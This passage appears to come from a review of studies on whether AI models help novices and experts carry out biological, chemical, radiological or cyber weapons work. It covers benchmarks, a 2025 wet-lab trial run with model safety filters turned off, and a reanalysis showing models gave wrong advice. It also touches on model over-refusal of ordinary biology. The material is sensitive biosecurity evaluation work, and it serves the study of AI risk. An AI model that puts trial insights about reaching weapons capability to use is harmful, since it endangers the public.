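| Virology Capabilities Test | Problems in virology laboratory work | 1.5 hours | Internet only 5.1%, with models 27.7%, experts 22.2% |
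| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | 1.5 hours | Internet only 10.4%, with models 41.3%, experts 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 1.5 hours | With models 25.3%, experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading papers and figures | 1.5 hours | With models 42.2%, models alone 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours | With models 27.8%, best model alone 21.1% |
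| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 6 hours | Higher with models than without |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for biology | 5 hours | On one of three tasks, internet only 16.7%, with models 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | A design problem in six parts | 13 hours | Internet only 58.2%, with models 53.4% |

Overall, Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the matching ratio of success rates. The researchers estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. If accuracy without models was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracy of 12% to 27% with them. The gain is large even at the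 bottom of that range, but participants with models still got most answers wrong.

The novices did better than experts on three of the four task sets with scores for experts working without AI. The comparison favours the novices, however, because they had up to an hour and a half per question and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. Some of the novices, though beginners in biology, also had experience in testing or prompting language models.

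Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which models did not help participants. The researchers had given every participant the main scientific paper behind the task, and they suggest this left less for a model to add. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other task sets came from models helping participants find the relevant literature.

On most of the task sets, the best model alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. More than 80% of participants with models tried to check the answers, but a novice who cannot recognise a correct answer may replace it with a wrong one. Participants with models were also overconfident, with an average accuracy of about 45% when they said they were 100% confident.

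The paper's claim about safeguards is less well supported than its accuracy results. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining hazardous information. The researchers got this figure by having an AI system look for signs of difficulty in participants' written comments and counting everyone who mentioned none. They did not ask about safeguards directly. The published percentages all fit a total of 77, more than the number of participants, so the count probably includes some people more than once. The same analysis found mentions of a model refusing in 22% of cases in the internet-only condition, where nobody was supposed to have a model, so it must have made mistakes.

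Many of the tasks would not have triggered refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models almost never refuse multiple-choice questions, a format that several of these task sets use. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Long-Form Virology to four models without human help, two of them refused most or all of the prompts. Safeguards may have made little difference to participants because few of the tasks looked dangerous.

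### What a benchmark can stand in for

Trials are slow and expensive, so developers often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that the model answers alone. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a 2026 RAND paper by Ellison, Lee and colleagues, examines which biology questions still distinguish newer models from older ones. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

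Many of the questions no longer gave useful information. For example, a question that every model gets right cannot show which model is better. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real danger, so a model's average score could stay almost the same while it improved on those tasks. Their relevance to danger is still a theory, and benchmark scores alone cannot confirm it.

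Benchmarks can measure whether a new model knows more than an old one, but they are a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it, because they can overestimate or underestimate a novice's results. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored almost twice as high as novices using them. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models beat the best model, though a few participants recognised questions that were online in full, which may have raised some scores.

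High-quality answers do not guarantee uplift either. In the Amazon trial, experts rated the model's instruction at expert level or above in 69% of the chemistry plans written with its help, but the plans still did not improve enough to meet the trial's standard for uplift.

### How far biology dominates

Nearly all the trials concern biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and nine of them dealt only or mainly with biology. Their own trial is the main evidence on the other three domains:

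| Domain | Instruction rated expert level or above | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

One group planned with the model, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it, then used it to revise their plans on another day. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. This rule reduces false alarms, but with only about 45 people in each group, it can miss a moderate effect.

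The comparison for revised plans is also flawed, because participants who revised their plans with the model had four extra hours and no group revised its plans without a model. Some of their improvement may have come simply from going over their plans again. This would exaggerate the uplift, so it cannot explain why there was no uplift in biology.

The radiological result was clearest in plans that participants wrote with the model from the start. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer crossed the threshold in a follow-up test. They do not report how often the original model refused, so its results may understate what a version with refusals removed could add.

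For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta asked pairs of people to plan a biological or chemical attack in six hours, with or without Llama 3, and found no significant uplift in either domain. Gupta and colleagues also list a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which covered a mixture of the four domains and found no significant uplift. Developers may test biology and chemistry differently. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer compared the model with an open-weight one in a human biology trial, but used the chemistry part of WMDP to assess chemical knowledge. The report cautions that a higher score on that part does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

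The cyber trials have weaker designs. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with both the search engine and Llama 3. Because everyone used the model second, practice could explain some or all of any improvement. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared just one beginner using an AI tool with 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier, so it provides almost no evidence about beginners in general.

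This gap is probably less serious for cyberattacks than for chemistry. A model such as GLM-5.3 can build a working attack on software without human help, so a test of the model alone comes close to measuring how much it would help an attacker. In chemistry, a person still has to do the laboratory work, and neither Amazon nor Meta asked participants to do any.

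## The 2025 laboratory trial with novices and its reanalysis

Most uplift trials ask participants for a written answer or a plan. In the summer of 2025, the American non-profit Active Site put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks and counted how many got the experiments to work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was the largest public one of its kind, and it found no significant benefit from models on its main measure. In November, a second team reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and argued that bad advice from the models could explain part of that result.

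### Five tasks in eight weeks

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

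The participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid, and the last was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The three "core" tasks in between were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA into a small loop called a plasmid, and producing a virus in human cells. Together, these three stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself.

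Participants received goals without instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff then checked whether each sample met the standard for success, without knowing which group it came from.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, some of the tasks were simplified, and participants did not have to combine the steps into a single project. But they also could not ask another person for help and had only eight weeks, which made it harder.

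### Turning off the filters

Hong and colleagues report that the models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters placed around a model. This matters even for harmless tasks, because the filters also block ordinary biology. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes putting one question about a laboratory method for clinical samples to six leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and the molecular biologist who wrote the question scored two of the open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5 at 75%. One question and one grader aren't enough to rank the models, but the refusal shows how a filter can hide a model's knowledge.

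The trial measured how useful the models were to beginners when the filters were off. It is therefore the closest laboratory evidence on what a beginner might gain from a model with its refusals removed.

The trial is not a perfect test of models without refusals, because a model can still refuse after someone turns off its filters. The trial's published results do not include a refusal rate. Parry, Williams and colleagues say in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed, which leaves open whether the others did too. Refusals were probably uncommon, since the tasks were harmless and participants readily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Any refusals would have made the models look less useful than they were.

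The participants also used closed models, not altered open-weight ones. Open-weight models have probably caught up with those models since then, though it is uncertain how far they lag behind closed models in biology.

### Results

The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

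Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average and usually needed fewer attempts.

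Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in growing cells was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and was statistically significant (p = 0.025). That result is weaker than it looks because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit from models, and did not correct for testing several tasks. The more common two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05.

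The group with models did better more consistently on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and for every step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the group with models reached it. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.) These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, and the first step is simply to start the task. A statistical analysis that accounts for this put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

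Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of struggling cells is an obvious thing to ask about.

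### What nine successes can rule out

The main result depends on the nine people who completed the core tasks. If two more people in the model group had completed them, that group's completion rate would have been higher than the other group's, at 7.8% compared with 6.6%.

The main measure, completing all three core tasks, also depends on whether the same people succeeded at each one. In the group with models, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four completed all three tasks. In the internet group, five people completed all three, although only nine produced the virus.

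The researchers had expected far more successes when they planned the trial. They assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 successes. At the success rate they found in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial found no significant difference, with a risk ratio of 0.79 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. It therefore can't rule out that the models doubled people's chances of success or that they cut them by three-quarters.

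The trial rules out some larger effects. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of the models. The researchers had planned for a gain of almost 22 points, which is far outside that interval. It now looks very unlikely that beginners with this amount of training and time would complete this work a third of the time with a 2025 model, although that was a reasonable belief before the trial.

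To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. There was a 95% probability, under the statistical model, that the true value lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability of any benefit.

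This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, because so few people had succeeded, and the estimate relies partly on the easier tasks. An attacker needs every step to work, so a model that makes it easier to grow cells adds little if the person still can't assemble the DNA.

### What the notebooks showed

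*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, examines the DNA task more closely. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, so a language model ought to be especially useful for them.

In the original analysis, this step looked easy. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the researchers coded 56 of those as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make both plasmids correctly. Most people seemed to know what to do but lack the skill to do it.

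The coding was too generous, however. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, and the researchers had counted the request as correct if the right pieces were among them. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used the notebooks to find out which pieces each person had used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
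| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On this count, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. With the original coding, the figure would have been 12 of 56 (21%).

In the new figures, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials but did not succeed used a combination that could not have worked. The other 17 had a workable plan and still failed. About two-thirds of these failures therefore involved a wrong choice that someone could have corrected before entering the laboratory.

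Participants may have made some of those wrong choices because they misunderstood or ignored good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem. In their analysis, participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but did not request the correct ones any sooner. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

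The count uses only each person's last attempt, so someone who tried a workable combination, failed and then switched to a bad one counts as having chosen wrongly. The two teams are also not entirely separate, since Hong and colleagues thank two of the four people behind the reanalysis for helping with the original study.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice

Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. Some people took the trial as confirmation that beginners fail because they lack this knowledge. If they are right, most novices would still be unable to do the work with a model that answered every question correctly, and removing its refusals would matter less than its correct answers might lead people to think. Others thought the 2025 models were not good enough, in which case the trial is reassuring only until better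 models arrive.

Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed to assemble the DNA, which is direct evidence that hands-on skill matters. The popularity of YouTube is also consistent with this, because a video can show far better than text how to handle a flask without contaminating it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, similarly warns in the Hindustan Times article that putting genetic material into cells does not simply produce a virus.

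But the results across tasks don't fit a simple version of this view. Growing cells depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and experts had expected novices to struggle with it. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher, and models also seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA, which starts with a problem that anyone could solve on a screen, was the only task where people with models did worse. If tacit knowledge were the main limit on what models can add, models should have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

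Rodriguez and colleagues therefore think the low uplift resulted partly from mistakes that later models would avoid. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that misled participants, and that newer models handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter as much as the first, because beginners often don't know what information to give a model.

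With good advice, about 25 of the 77 people with models (32%) might have completed the DNA task, compared with 18% of the internet group, a risk ratio of about 1.8. This rough estimate assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have used a workable combination and that 41% of them would have succeeded.

This is close to a best case. The 29 people who had a workable plan were probably more careful or more able than the 31 who did not, so the others might have succeeded less often even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done, and say only that the laboratory success rate "could be as high as 41%".

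Those who stress hands-on skill can also reply that no one has yet shown that better advice produces more success in the laboratory. The 2026 models write better answers, but the trial gives reason not to assume that good answers lead to good experiments. According to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial had access to o3, and it did not give them a clear advantage.

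The counterargument is that troubleshooting questions were the wrong test. Experts write them in technical language and include the relevant details, whereas a novice in the trial might leave out an important fact. The 2025 models could therefore be excellent at answering experts' questions but unreliable with novices' questions. Testing newer models on questions that novices asked, as SecureBio and RAND did, better indicates what answers a beginner would get, though it can't show what the beginner would do next.

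Other recent tests also don't require anyone to carry out the model's suggestions. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026) discusses a RAND report on whether AI agents can design DNA that a laboratory machine could make. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that earlier tests relied on images chosen for scientific papers, which are tidier than the failed experiments and unclear images of everyday work. A model that can interpret a failed experiment would have one of the skills that people usually class as tacit.

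A repeat of the trial with 2026 models could settle much of the dispute. If bad advice was the main barrier, the success rate for assembling DNA should rise well above 16% in the group with models and stay near 18% in the group without them. If lack of hands-on skill was the main barrier, more people should choose the right pieces, but few more should succeed in assembling the DNA. No one appears to have published such a trial as of November 2026.

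### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. Parry and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
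| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists were furthest from the actual rates, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for beginners. However, the virologists' median forecasts imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is closer to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 than the superforecasters' implied figure of 2. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

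The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They would have reacted more to a positive result. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their estimate, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill.

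After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They probably made these predictions without knowing how many participants had used the wrong pieces of DNA. Someone who had read the reanalysis might reasonably expect a larger increase, at least on that task.

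### The cost and speed of trials

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to a co-author's post for METR. The post compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two sets of biology questions. Money was therefore less of an obstacle than finding people who could run such a complicated study. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an extra model with participants already taking part adds little to the total.

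The trial's slowness is harder to fix, because developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants received two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session, and the reanalysis almost nine months after that.

The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from model releases, and using them to check whether the quicker question-based tests are a good guide. Developers would still use those tests for each release. They would also build safeguards before a trial showed an urgent need, because good filters take months to develop and early versions block too many legitimate questions.

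The Active Site trial tested only novices, so it can't show what experts would gain. A trial with experts would be even harder to run, because experts are more difficult to recruit and researchers would have to decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before.

The proposal for twice-yearly trials also depends on developers being able to act on the results. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the filters the same week. With an open-weight model, the trial would have to happen before release.
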